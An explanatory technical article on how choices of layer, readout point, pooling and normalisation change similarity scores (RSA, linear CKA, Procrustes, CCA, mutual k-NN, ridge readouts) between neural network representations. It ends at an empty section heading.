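# How layer choice, pooling and normalisation distort comparisons of neural network representations

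## What is compared when two networks' representations are compared

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a series of steps. After each step, the network holds the input as a list of numbers, called activations. Recording the activations at one place in the network for many inputs gives a matrix with one row per input and one column per activation. This matrix is the network's representation of those inputs at that place. Researchers compare two representations by computing a score of how similar their matrices are for the same inputs.

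Researchers use these scores to ask whether networks that start from different random weights end up with similar internal solutions, which layer of one design corresponds to which layer of another, and which network most resembles an area of the brain. The oldest of the common methods is representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Kriegeskorte and colleagues proposed in neuroscience in 2008. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues applied centred kernel alignment (CKA) to neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). In 2021, Ding and colleagues and Williams and colleagues added distances based on the classical Procrustes problem of finding the rotation that best aligns one set of points with another.

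A single similarity score is hard to interpret, so most published conclusions are comparative. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) observe in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* that researchers now routinely conclude one model resembles a given system, such as another network or a brain area, more closely than another model does. Such a conclusion depends on a series of decisions, and the choice of similarity formula comes near the end.

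### One claim and the steps behind it

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) reported in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that more capable language models align better with vision models, meaning that they arrange a set of captions more like a vision model arranges the matching pictures. They measured capability by how well each language model predicts ordinary text, and found a roughly linear relation between capability and alignment. To produce each alignment score, the analyst chooses inputs, runs the networks, reads a layer, combines positions or tokens, centres and scales the resulting vectors, computes a similarity, and summarises over layers.

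The inputs were 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. The pairing makes the comparison possible because row 17 of the picture matrix and row 17 of the caption matrix refer to the same pair, although the two networks receive different data. Running the networks also involves choices, such as the size of the input. Leutenegger (2026), in *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation convention*, ran networks trained on 32-pixel images on pictures at six sizes from 32 to 224 pixels.

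A layer is one processing step in a network, and a unit is one of the numbers in its output. In a convolutional network, the older standard design for images, a layer slides a set of small filters over the picture. Each filter produces a grid of responses, called a feature map or channel. A layer with 64 channels on a grid of 56 by 56 positions therefore has 200,704 units. A transformer, the design behind current language models and many vision models, works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a text and small square patches in an image. Each layer outputs one activation vector per token. Vision transformers often add a class token, which corresponds to no patch and whose vector is used as a summary of the whole image.

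Most modern networks also have residual connections. A block of layers computes a function $f(x)$ of its input $x$, and the network passes on the sum $x + f(x)$. "The output of block 12" can then mean either $f(x)$ or the sum, which are different matrices. From here on, "readout point" means the exact place where the analyst records activations, including whether it is before or after such an addition.

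At this stage each input usually still has many vectors, one per image position or token, but the formulas take one row per input. Pooling combines them into one vector. For a feature map, the two common options are flattening and global average pooling. Flattening joins the vectors of all positions end to end, which keeps the position information, while global average pooling loses it by averaging each channel over all positions. In the layer above, flattening leaves 200,704 columns and averaging leaves 64. Huh and colleagues used the class token for the vision models and the average of all tokens for the language models. They also tried the caption's last token, a natural candidate in a model that processes text from left to right, but saw no strong alignment signal.

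The next step is centring and scaling. Centring subtracts each unit's mean over the inputs, and standardising also divides by the unit's standard deviation. Huh and colleagues used two other operations. They cut off activation values above the 95th percentile, because transformers tend to have a few units with extreme values, and they divided each vector by its length. They then computed mutual k-NN, a measure of shared nearest neighbours, with ten neighbours per input.

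That gives one score for one pair of layers. A vision model with 24 layers and a language model with 36 have 864 such pairs, and nobody knows in advance which pairs should be similar, so scores were computed for the pairs and the highest was kept.

Later studies of the same claim show that the steps around the formula affect the result. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, examined the scores for every pair of layers, not only the highest. On the Wikipedia captions, the vision model DINOv3 and the language model Qwen3-8B agreed most at layers 21 and 30, with a score of 0.143. That score means an average of 1.4 shared neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.1 for unrelated representations. Final layers never gave the highest score, so an analyst who compared only those layers would get a lower score, sometimes far lower.

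The choice of inputs also affects the comparison. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the set from 1,024 pairs to about a million in *Back into Plato's Cave*, the link between capability and alignment became much weaker. Herbst and colleagues, using newer language models, found that scores on a knowledge test had a correlation of 0.46 with alignment on the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with alignment on a data set of long, careful human descriptions.

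### The measures

Let $X$ be an $n \times p$ matrix and $Y$ an $n \times q$ matrix. The rows of both represent the same $n$ inputs in the same order, and the columns represent the $p$ units of one system and the $q$ units of the other. Row $i$ of $X$ is $x_i$. No column of $X$ corresponds to any particular column of $Y$, and the measures differ mainly in how they deal with this lack of correspondence.

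RSA avoids the problem by comparing relations between inputs. For each system it builds a representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM), the table of distances between all pairs of inputs, and then correlates the two tables:

$$D^X_{ij} = d(x_i, x_j), \qquad \mathrm{RSA}(X,Y) = \rho_s\big(\mathrm{vec}\,D^X,\ \mathrm{vec}\,D^Y\big)$$

Here $\mathrm{vec}$ lists the entries for the $n(n-1)/2$ distinct pairs, and $\rho_s$ is Spearman's rank correlation. The definition doesn't specify the distance $d$, so "RSA" refers to a family of measures that behave differently. A common choice is correlation distance, which is one minus the Pearson correlation between two activation vectors across units. Other choices include Euclidean and cosine distance.

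Linear CKA also compares relations between inputs, but uses inner products. With every column of $X$ and $Y$ centred,

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\langle XX^\top, YY^\top\rangle}{\|XX^\top\|_F\,\|YY^\top\|_F} = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The left-hand form compares two $n \times n$ tables of inner products between inputs; the right-hand form sums the squared covariances between every unit of one system and every unit of the other. They are equal, and the score runs from 0 to 1.

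Procrustes distance lines the two systems up directly. It is the mismatch that remains after the best rotation (or reflection) $Q$:

$$d_P(X,Y) = \min_{Q^\top Q = I}\|XQ - Y\|_F = \big(\|X\|_F^2 + \|Y\|_F^2 - 2\|X^\top Y\|_*\big)^{1/2}$$

with $\|\cdot\|_*$ the sum of singular values. Low values mean high similarity. The minimisation needs equal widths, although the right-hand expression also works when $p$ and $q$ differ. Many analysts first centre both matrices and scale each to $\|\cdot\|_F = 1$, and some report the square.

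Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of the units in each system such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible, then for further pairs uncorrelated with the earlier ones:

$$\rho_i = \max_{w_i,\,v_i}\ \mathrm{corr}(Xw_i,\ Yv_i), \qquad \bar\rho = \frac{1}{\min(p,q)}\sum_i \rho_i$$

The score is the mean of the $\rho_i$ or of their squares.

Mutual k-NN ignores distances except for deciding who is near whom. If $N_X(i)$ is the set of the $k$ inputs nearest to input $i$ in $X$, then

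$$m_k(X,Y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}$$

A similar score divides the number of shared neighbours by the size of the union of the two sets. An input that shares five of ten neighbours contributes 0.5 under the formula above and 0.33 under this variant. The two are easy to mix up. Huh and colleagues divide by $k$ in their appendix but describe the score as intersection over union in their summary table.

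The ridge readout is common in work on brains. It predicts one system's responses from the other's activations with a linear regression that penalises large weights:

$$\hat W = \arg\min_W \|Y - XW\|_F^2 + \alpha\|W\|_F^2$$

The score is the accuracy of the prediction on inputs not used in the fit. Leutenegger describes a full procedure for brain scans, where each column of $Y$ is a voxel, a small cube of brain tissue. He divides 720 images into eight parts and predicts the responses to each part with a model fitted on the other seven. For every voxel, he chooses $\alpha$ from 29 values between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{8}$ by splitting the training images again. He standardises the network's units with means and standard deviations from the training images only, and reports the median correlation between predicted and measured responses over reliable voxels. Unlike the other formulas here, this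 measure is asymmetric, because predicting the brain from the network is a different task from predicting the network from the brain.

### What leaves a score unaltered

A measure is invariant to a change if applying that change to a representation never alters the score. The order of units is arbitrary, so nearly everyone wants a score that stays the same when columns are reordered, but people disagree about which other invariances a measure should have. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) lists the usual candidates, and for most measures the formula shows which ones hold. Linear CKA is invariant to rotating $X$ to $XQ$ because $QQ^\top$ is the identity, so $XX^\top$ stays the same. Adding a constant vector to every row doesn't change Euclidean distances, since the constant cancels in $x_i - x_j$.

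The table gives the result for each measure in its common forms. For the ridge readout it refers to changes in the predicting system.

| Measure | Rotation | Uniform scaling | Any invertible linear map | Constant added to a unit | Rescaling of single units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA, correlation distance | changes | same | changes | changes | changes |
| RSA, Euclidean distance | same | same | changes | same | changes |
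| Linear CKA | same | same | changes | same | changes |
| Procrustes, raw matrices | same | changes | changes | changes | changes |
| Procrustes, centred and scaled to unit norm | same | same | changes | same | changes |
| CCA | same | same | same | same | same |
| Mutual k-NN, cosine similarity | same | same | changes | changes | changes |
| Ridge readout, centred units | same | same, if the search for α is wide enough | changes | same | changes |
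| Ridge readout, standardised units | changes | same | changes | same | same |

For the first row, Klabunde and colleagues mark RSA as invariant to translation, but note that this depends on the distance. Correlation distance is unchanged when a constant is added to all units of an input, but, as Leutenegger points out, it can change when a constant is added to one unit across all inputs. For example, two inputs with activations (1, 0, −1) and (−1, 0, 1) in three units have a correlation of −1, so their correlation distance is 2, the largest possible. Adding 10 to the first unit for both inputs raises the correlation to 0.98 and reduces the distance to 0.02, while the Euclidean distance stays at 2.83.

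CCA gives the same result after any invertible linear map of the activations. The argument for this invariance is that a following layer could undo such a map, so the map need not affect what the network does. Kornblith and colleagues gave two reasons against it. One is a theorem that if a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, any measure with this invariance returns the same result for every representation of full rank. To prove it, suppose $X$ and $X'$ have the same width and both have rank $n$, the number of inputs. Then some invertible $A$ satisfies $XA = X'$, and the measure must treat $X$ and $XA$ alike. The theorem often applies to convolutional layers because they often have more units than there are test images.

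Their other reason is that the scale of directions carries information. Let $u_i$ and $\lambda_i$ be the principal directions of $XX^\top$ and their variances, and let $v_j$ and $\mu_j$ be those of $YY^\top$. The mean squared canonical correlation averages the overlaps $\langle u_i, v_j\rangle^2$ with equal weight. Linear CKA weights each overlap by $\lambda_i\mu_j$, so a direction that explains almost no variance has little effect on it, even though that direction counts fully in CCA.

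Kornblith and colleagues tested similarity measures on ten convolutional networks with the same ten-layer design but different starting weights. Each layer of one network should be most similar to its counterpart, the layer in the same position, in another. Linear CKA identified the counterpart in 99.3% of cases, linear regression in 45.4% and mean CCA in 1.4%. Every measure did reasonably well on transformers, whose layers all have the same width, so CCA does not always fail. The test assumes that counterpart layers are the most similar. This is plausible for networks with the same design, but the results tell us little about networks of different kinds.

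No measure has since performed best in every setting. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025) ran 24 measures through six tests with a known or designed answer. Linear CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for vision models and eleventh for networks that process graphs. The benchmark includes two Procrustes distances that differ only in whether the analyst scales the centred matrices to unit norm, a step that papers often mention only briefly. In two cases, this step affected the results as much as a change of measure did. On one graph network, the scaled version correlated at 0.63 with differences between the models' outputs, and the unscaled one at −0.18. On a language model, the unscaled version was far better at separating models trained on true labels from models trained on partly random ones, scoring 0.86 against 0.49 out of a maximum of 1.

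A theoretical result suggests that the choice of measure should matter little for some networks. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) distinguish a weak match, in which a linear map plus a constant converts one network's layer activations into the other's, from a strong match, in which individual units correspond up to rescaling. They prove that if two networks match weakly at two adjacent layers, every unit the task uses has a counterpart in the other network. Loose and strict measures would therefore agree for minimal networks on hard tasks, which use most of their units. But the result assumes a weak match, which the analyst must establish with some measure at some pair of readout points, and real networks are rarely minimal. It also concerns full activation vectors, so it does not cover activations averaged over positions.

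### What invariance does not cover

Let $H$ be everything a network computes on the inputs, and let $g$ be the analyst's choices of readout point, pooling, centring and scaling. The measure $m$ is computed on $g(H)$. Applying a transformation to which $m$ is invariant to $g(H)$ does not change the result, but replacing $g$ with another choice $g'$ may change it. Khaous and Wisniewski make this point about how the analyst selects and groups inputs before constructing any matrix. It applies equally to the choice of layer.

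Some settings match a column of the table. Centring adds a constant to each unit, so it cannot affect linear CKA, which centres anyway, but it can affect mutual k-NN with cosine similarity. Standardising also rescales each unit, so only CCA and the standardised ridge readout are unaffected. Dividing each input's vector by its length matches no column, because each input is scaled by its own factor. This affects linear CKA but not cosine or correlation distances.

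The table does not cover pooling. Global average pooling is a linear map from the flattened matrix to a much narrower one, but it is not invertible, so even CCA is not invariant to it. The order of the processing steps also matters. Mutual k-NN is unaffected by rotations of the matrix it receives, but the full pipeline of Huh and colleagues is affected by them because it first clips large values unit by unit. A rotation before the clipping would change which values exceed the threshold.

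### When a setting is a confound

Suppose A and C each have a similarity score with B, and the gap between the scores is $G = s_A - s_C$. Changing one setting shifts the scores by $\delta_A$ and $\delta_C$. The new gap is

$$G' = G + (\delta_A - \delta_C)$$

The average of the two shifts is the common effect. It changes every score by the same amount, so it cancels when the scores are compared. The difference $\delta_A - \delta_C$ is the differential effect, which can widen, close or reverse the gap between the scores. The gap reverses when C's gain exceeds A's by more than the original gap. Khaous and Wisniewski introduced this distinction in a study of vowels in speech models. They extend it to many systems by reporting the mean and variance of the shifts.

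From here on, a confound is a setting that affects the compared systems unequally and so changes the conclusion. Both conditions are necessary. If system A is more similar to B than C is, and a setting halves that gap, A still ranks above C. The setting is therefore not a confound for a claim about ranking, but it may be one for the claim that A is *much* closer to B.

A large shift in alignment scores can be harmless. When Herbst and colleagues shortened their detailed captions, scores fell, but the order of the model pairs hardly changed. Conversely, a setting that looks neutral can distort a comparison. Taking the maximum score over layer pairs applies the same rule to every model, but a deeper model has more layer pairs. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that this alone raises its expected score, even when the representations have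 nothing in common.

Some settings change the result of a comparison because they change what is being measured, and these are not confounds. Huh and colleagues first tried CKA and found only a very weak trend. The trend became clearer as they moved gradually from a measure over all pairs of inputs to one over near neighbours. CKA depends partly on how similarly two models place unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, and they argued that this need not matter for their purpose. Two models can agree about neighbours without agreeing about the whole arrangement, or the reverse, and it is legitimate to study either kind of agreement.

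The practical test for whether a setting is a confound is whether it belongs in the sentence that states the result. The claim "stronger language models agree more with vision models about which items are near neighbours" includes what the measure compares, so a weak trend under CKA does not contradict it. Nobody would want to defend the claim "stronger language models agree more with vision models, provided the stronger ones also have more layers to search", so the number of layers is a confound there. The choice of readout point can be part of the result or a confound, depending on the question. Reading the final layers makes sense for finding out what two networks have in common just before their outputs. Anyone who read only those layers to find out whether the networks share anything at all would be misled by the scores of Herbst and colleagues.

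## Which layer is read, and at which point inside it

Two networks often have different numbers of layers, and even when the number is the same, layer 7 may not perform the same function in both. Before computing a score, the analyst has to choose a layer from each network and a point inside each layer at which to read the representation.

### Four ways to pair layers

Suppose one network has 12 layers and the other has 48. The table shows which layer of the larger network each rule assigns to layers 1, 6 and 12 of the smaller one.

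| Rule | Layer 1 | Layer 6 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same index | 1 | 6 | 12 |
| Relative depth, layer number times four | 4 | 24 | 48 |
| Relative depth, first and last layers matched | 1 | 22 | 48 |
| Function, here "last layer before the output" | none | none | 48 |
| Best match by search | any of 48 | any of 48 | any of 48 |

The same-index rule leaves three quarters of the larger network out of the comparison. Relative depth pairs layers that lie the same fraction of the way through their networks. The analyst can do this in at least two ways, by multiplying the smaller network's layer number by four or by matching the two ends and spacing the other layers evenly between them. Pairing by function matches layers that play the same role, such as the last layers before the output or the layers from which some property of the input is easiest to read. A search scores all 576 pairs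 and keeps either the highest-scoring pair overall or the highest-scoring pair for each layer of the smaller network, in which case several layers can share a partner.

### How well the rules work

Comparing layers with the same index is reasonable when two networks have the same design and started from the same weights. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (Lee, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used this rule to compare language models with versions of them that had further training in reasoning.

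Pairing layers by index works badly when the networks differ in depth. DistilGPT-2 is a six-layer language model made by copying every other layer of the 12-layer GPT-2 and training the result to imitate the original. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *What Survives Distillation?*, compared the two with linear CKA on 1,000 short stories, numbering layers from 0. Pairing the student's last layer, 5, with the teacher's layer 5, which is only halfway through its network, gave a score of 0.314. Pairing it with the teacher's last layer, 11, gave 0.790. The mean score rose from 0.752 for same-index pairs to 0.921 for pairs matched by proportional depth, but the paper lists three same-index pairs and six proportional ones, so the last-layer scores are the cleaner comparison.

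A shift of this size can reverse a ranking. A hypothetical 12-layer student that scores 0.6 against the same teacher at the last layer would get that score under both rules. It would therefore rank above DistilGPT-2 under the same-index rule and below it under relative depth.

Matching layers by relative depth still left open how to round in this study. Faumi and Sumanathilaka's formula rounds down, which pairs the student's layers 3 and 4 with the teacher's layers 6 and 8. They use those pairs to analyse next-word predictions, but their list for CKA has the teacher's layers 7 and 9 instead, which matches rounding to the nearest whole number.

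The broadest support for relative depth comes from Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*. They used mutual k-NN with ten neighbours to compare all layers of 24 language models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, on 2,048 web texts. For every pair of models, layers at similar fractions of the depth agreed significantly more than other layers did. For one text, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of their ten nearest neighbours, while layers 10 and 30 of Llama shared none. But the correspondence is loose. Llama has 32 layers and Gemma has 42, so strict relative depth would pair layer 10 with layer 13.

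Matching layers by relative depth fails for some functions. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) reports where in each model a linear probe (a fitted linear map) best recovers the grammatical links between words. The best point is in the eighth of 12 blocks in GPT-2 and right after the eighth of 28 in GPT-J. Matching by index happens to pair these points, while matching by relative depth would pair GPT-2's eighth block with roughly the 18th of GPT-J. The study trained only one probe at each point, so the exact positions of these peaks are uncertain.

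Matching layers by relative depth has a different problem when a network is deeper than it needs to be. Kornblith and colleagues found that deepening a convolutional network mostly inserts new layers between the old ones, as this matching requires. But when they repeated the layers eight times, more than half of the network became very similar to its last layer, and classifiers trained on each layer stopped improving before the halfway point. Matching by relative depth would then pair a middle layer that is still refining the representation in a shallower network with a middle layer in the deeper one, where the refinement has already ended.

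### Readout points inside a layer

In a convolutional network, a layer usually applies its filters, then a normalisation step, then an activation function, often ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. If two inputs produce the activations (−3, 1) and (−1, 1), these are a distance of 2 apart before ReLU and identical after it. Because ReLU discards information, a score can differ depending on whether activations are read before or after it, even if the score has all the invariances discussed earlier.

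Similarity scores can also depend on whether activations are recorded inside a residual block or after the residual addition. Kornblith and colleagues found that in a 62-layer residual network, activations recorded after the additions resembled each other across blocks, while activations from inside the blocks did not. Comparing one network after the addition with another inside the block could therefore give a low similarity score even if the two networks work in the same way.

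Transformers offer more places to read. Each block has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward step, which processes each token separately. In the "pre-norm" design, which *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) studies, a block computes

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell\big(\mathrm{Norm}(h_{\ell-1})\big)$$

where $F_\ell$ stands for the attention and feed-forward steps. The running sum $h_\ell$ is called the residual stream. Its overall size has little effect on the next block, which normalises its input first, so the stream can grow very large. In the older "post-norm" design, each step computes $\mathrm{Norm}(h + F(h))$, which keeps the stream bounded. "The output of block 8" is therefore a normalised vector in BERT, a post-norm model, and an unnormalised one in GPT-2, a pre-norm model.

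Pre-norm networks normalise once more just before the output, so "the final layer" can mean the vector before or after that step. If a series of layers ends with the normalised vector, its last entry is read at a different point from the others, and a jump in similarity there may come from the normalisation alone.

Common labels do not always identify which activations were read. *Beyond Output Matching* (2026) describes training a compressed language model so that its layers stay similar to the original's under CKA. The method reads block outputs and avoids "prenormalization activations", on the grounds that their scale and extreme values distort the comparison. In a pre-norm network, however, a block's output is the same vector that enters the next block's normalisation, so both labels can describe it.

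### What the readout point contributes

Lee and colleagues recorded 11 sites in every layer. Six belong to the attention step: its normalised input, the queries, keys and values projected from that input, and the combined result before and after a final projection. The other five belong to the feed-forward step, from its normalised input to its output. The team computed linear CKA between all pairs of sites within each model and used the resulting table to give each site a coordinate. They then averaged the 11 coordinates in each layer and measured how far the average moved between the base model and the reasoning-trained one.

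Averaging prevents any single site from deciding the result, but it also hides what each site contributes. If two sites in a layer move in opposite directions, the movements cancel. There is good evidence that the averaged profile identifies layers that matter for performance. When the researchers copied the weights of those layers into another version of the same model, accuracy on 87 mathematics problems rose by 3.2 percentage points on average, and the layers did better than the average of other positions in all 18 comparisons. This doesn't show which of the 11 sites were responsible for the profile. The sites also aren't fully comparable between designs. In OLMo 3, a post-norm model, the two input sites are the residual stream, but in the pre-norm models none of the sites is.

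Takagi (2022), in *On the Effect of Pre-training for Transformer in Different Modality*, trained transformers on simulated robot control and used linear CKA to compare each of 108 modules separately before and after training. In a network that started from random weights, 34 modules passed his threshold for having changed least. These included all 24 layer-normalisation modules in the network's blocks and 10 of the other 84 modules. Takagi chose the threshold by eye to capture the visible peaks, and his main text and appendix give different values for it (0.23 and 0.38), so the count describes a pattern and is not a statistical test.

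Takagi suggests that layer normalisation may play a part in the effect of pre-training. A simpler explanation, which he did not test, is that the result depends more on where he recorded than on normalisation. None of the 108 modules outputs the residual stream itself. The normalisation modules come closest, because each outputs a rescaled copy of it, while most other modules output only what one step computes. The stream still contains the original input plus everything added since, so it may change less than any single contribution does. Eight of the ten remaining modules on the list also fit this explanation, because they are the linear maps that come directly after a normalisation.

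He also had to compare this network with one that had twice as many modules, so he averaged the scores of neighbouring modules in the larger network to line the two up. Neighbouring modules are different kinds of readout point, so he sometimes averaged a normalisation score with an attention score, and the two curves no longer show the same thing at the same position.

In other cases the readout point hardly matters. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) compares a language model before and after reinforcement learning at three points: the residual stream, the attention output and the feed-forward output. All three CKA curves fall smoothly with depth and stay close together. The paper attributes this to the attention and feed-forward steps both taking the residual stream as input, so that a change in the stream spreads to both. The comparison is between two versions of one model, so it would be risky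 to expect the same agreement between models of different designs.

### Reading before or after a normalisation

Layer normalisation takes the activation vector $u$ of one input or token and computes

$$L(u) = \gamma \odot \frac{u - \mu(u)\mathbf{1}}{\sigma(u)} + \beta$$

where $\mu(u)$ and $\sigma(u)$ are the mean and standard deviation over the units of that vector, $\odot$ multiplies unit by unit, and the network learns the gain $\gamma$ and the offset $\beta$. In the earlier table of invariances, $\beta$ is a constant added to a unit and $\gamma$ is a rescaling of single units. Dividing by $\sigma(u)$ acts like dividing each vector by its length, which the table does not cover. CCA ignores $\beta$ and $\gamma$ but not the division, so none of the measures introduced so far is certain to give the same score before and after layer normalisation. Batch normalisation, which is common in convolutional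 networks, is simpler. After training, it multiplies each unit by a fixed number and adds another, the same for every input. CCA therefore gives the same score on both sides of it, while linear CKA can change.

*Representation of syntax in LLMs* compares probes trained on GPT-2's residual stream before and after layer normalisation. The best accuracy was 0.7755 before and 0.7741 after. The difference averaged 0.005 over all readout points and exceeded 0.015 only in the deepest part of the network, where the stream grows sharply. But the probe works on differences between word vectors, so $\beta$ cancels, and its fitted matrix can absorb $\gamma$ and the subtraction of the mean. That leaves only the division by $\sigma(u)$ to cause a difference. Linear CKA has no fitted matrix to absorb $\gamma$, so the small effect here does not show that CKA scores would be equally stable.

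### Can a measure find the right layer?

The result of a search over layers depends on how good the measure guiding it is. Kornblith and colleagues tested such measures by matching layers to their counterparts across random seeds. Besides the convolutional networks, they used ten translation transformers with 12 sublayers each, and read every sublayer at four points. The table gives the percentage of correct matches.

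| Measure | Convolutional | After normalising | After the gain | After attention or feed-forward | After the residual addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4 | 85.3 | 85.3 | 94.9 | 90.9 |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 95.3 | 95.2 |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9 | 78.2 | 83.0 | 89.5 | 75.9 |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1 | 85.4 | 86.9 | 90.8 | 84.7 |
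| PWCCA | 11.1 | 88.5 | 88.9 | 96.1 | 87.0 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 78.1 | 83.7 | 76.0 | 36.9 |
| Linear HSIC | 22.2 | – | – | – | – |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 78.6 | 95.6 | 86.0 | 73.6 |
| CKA, Gaussian kernel, width 0.2 | 80.6 | 76.5 | 73.1 | 70.5 | 76.2 |
| CKA, Gaussian kernel, width 0.4 | 99.1 | 92.3 | 96.5 | 89.1 | 98.1 |
| CKA, Gaussian kernel, width 0.8 | 99.3 | 80.8 | 95.8 | 93.6 | 90.0 |

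SVCCA applies CCA to only the main principal components, and PWCCA gives more weight to the correlations that account for more of the representation. Linear HSIC is linear CKA without the normalising denominator. The Gaussian versions of CKA replace inner products with a similarity that decreases with distance. The Gaussian's width controls how fast it decreases and is set to a fraction of the median distance.

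Random guessing would be right about 11% of the time for the convolutional networks and 8% for the transformers. Mean CCA's accuracy is far below that in the convolutional networks, which suggests that it systematically scores wrong layers higher than the correct one.

In the transformers, the ranking of the measures depends on the readout point. After the gain, linear CKA beats both versions of CCA. After the residual addition, linear CKA drops to 73.6%, while CCA with squared correlations reaches 95.2%. CCA scores the same immediately before and after the gain, because the gain only rescales units and CCA is invariant to that rescaling, but linear CKA improves by 17 points.

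The test is useful for rejecting a measure. If a measure cannot match layers between near-identical networks, there is little reason to trust it to match layers in a search. A pass is weaker evidence, because the test assumes that layers with the same index correspond and checks only which layer ranks first. A measure could therefore pass even if the sizes of its scores meant very little. The test also compares layers, whereas most published claims compare models. A pass applies only to the readout point tested, so the 95.6% that linear CKA achieved elsewhere in the block may not hold for the residual stream.

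### The best layer depends on the other settings

Even with a good measure, the best layer to read can depend on which tokens are read. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) gave the language model Qwen3-14B picture captions and asked it to imagine the scenes. They compared its activations with those of the vision model DINOv2 on the matching pictures, using a version of CKA that corrects for small-sample bias. Intermediate layers aligned best with DINOv2 on the prompt tokens, but late layers aligned well on the tokens that Qwen3-14B generated in reply. They leave the reason as an open question.

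Their main comparison uses the default readout, the final layer, and averages over tokens. It gives an alignment of 0.410 for generated tokens and 0.184 for the prompt. The final layer suits generated tokens better than prompt tokens, so part of the gap may come from the choice of layer, even though both kinds of token were treated in the same way.

The best-matching pair of layers can also depend on which model is used to predict the other. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (He, Trott and Khosla, 2025) fitted ridge regressions in both directions between every layer of a vision model and every layer of several language models. Alignment was low in the earliest layers and peaked in the middle to late ones. Even early language layers predicted late vision layers well. In the other direction, early vision layers predicted every language layer poorly, and late vision layers predicting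 late language layers gave the best results.

### Searching for the best layer or fixing it in advance

The argument for reporting the best layer is that nobody knows beforehand which layer will show the most similarity. Herbst and colleagues never found the peak at the final layers. The best position also varies with the kind of token and the direction of prediction, so using a fixed layer can unintentionally favour one system.

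Fixing the layer, on the other hand, makes clear which layer the result describes. Others can then check on new models whether the last layers before the output agree, whereas a finding that some pair of layers agrees may refer to early layers in one model and late layers in the next. Searching for the best match also gives deeper networks more chances to score well by luck, and it can mislead when many layers are nearly alike, as in the very deep convolutional network, because tiny differences then decide which layer scores highest.

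As with the final layers, the better option depends on the claim. A search suits claims about any shared structure. A fixed layer suits claims about one stage of processing, if the analyst chose it for a stated reason before seeing the scores. An analyst can combine the two by finding the best layer on one set of inputs and computing the reported score on another. Averaging across layers avoids having to choose one. When Wang and colleagues averaged the activations of all layers for generated tokens, alignment was about as high as at the best single layer. They showed this for one language model and one vision model, so it is promising but not yet a general rule.

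## Combining positions in images: flattening, averaging and matching

Let $v_{i,s}$ be the activation vector at position $s$ of picture $i$, taken at the chosen readout point in an image model. The vector has one entry for each of $C$ channels, and each picture has $S$ positions (feature-map cells or patches). Choosing how to combine these $S$ vectors into one row means deciding whether it matters where in the picture something is.

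### Ways to combine positions

| Rule | What it gives for each picture | What counts as the same |
|---|---|---|
| Flattening | One row of $S \times C$ numbers | The same vector at every position |
| Global average pooling | One row of $C$ numbers | The same average in every channel, however it is spread over the picture |
| Coarse grid of $G$ cells | One row of $G \times C$ numbers | The same averages in every cell; movement within a cell has no effect |
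| Each position as its own sample | $S$ rows of $C$ numbers | The same pattern over pictures and positions, up to one change of channels shared by all positions |
| Class token | One row, as wide as a token | The same value of the network's own summary |
| Best shift | A flattened row, after sliding the whole grid | The same pattern after the slide |
| Free matching | No row, only a similarity for each pair of pictures | The same vectors, in any places |

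Flattened rows take up a lot of memory, about 8 gigabytes for 10,000 pictures in a layer with 64 channels on a 56 by 56 grid. Linear CKA can still be computed without averaging over positions, because it only needs inner products between pictures. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) compute its terms on small batches and average them, using an estimator that makes the result independent of the batch size. Wide rows also raise the score that unrelated networks get by chance, as a later section explains.

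Averaging patches within each block of a coarse grid is a middle option between flattening and averaging over the whole image. *Seeing without Looking* (2026), a study of models that process images and text together, divides a grid of 24 by 24 patches into 16 blocks of 6 by 6 and averages the patches in each block. It uses the averages to compare blocks within a picture, but joining them end to end would give one row per picture for comparing networks. Using a single block is the same as global average pooling, and using 576 blocks is the same as flattening. The section on visual cortex describes an experiment that varies the size of the grid.

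An analyst can also keep each channel's largest or smallest value instead of its mean. *How to Embed Matters* (2026) tested these options on satellite images, using the pooled vectors to predict properties such as land cover and biomass. The mean was the most reliable choice for both a convolutional network and a vision transformer, and the transformer's class token did about as well. This is a good reason to use the mean for prediction, but weaker evidence for using it to compare networks, because a pooled vector can predict land cover well and still lose much of what two networks have in common.

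The class token differs from the other rules because the network does the combining. At each layer, the token takes in a weighted average of vectors computed from the patches, with weights that depend on the image. *Maximizing the Position Embedding for Vision Transformers with Global Average Pooling* (2025) points out that averaging ignores shifts by construction, while a class token does so only if the network learns to. The token is also a poor summary of the image in early layers. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) ran a transformer with the patches cut off from the class token in layers 1 to 11, and concluded from the resulting accuracy that the token gathers information about the whole image mostly at the last layer. Comparing class tokens across layers may therefore show a late jump that does not occur in the patches.

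### Position between pictures and position between networks

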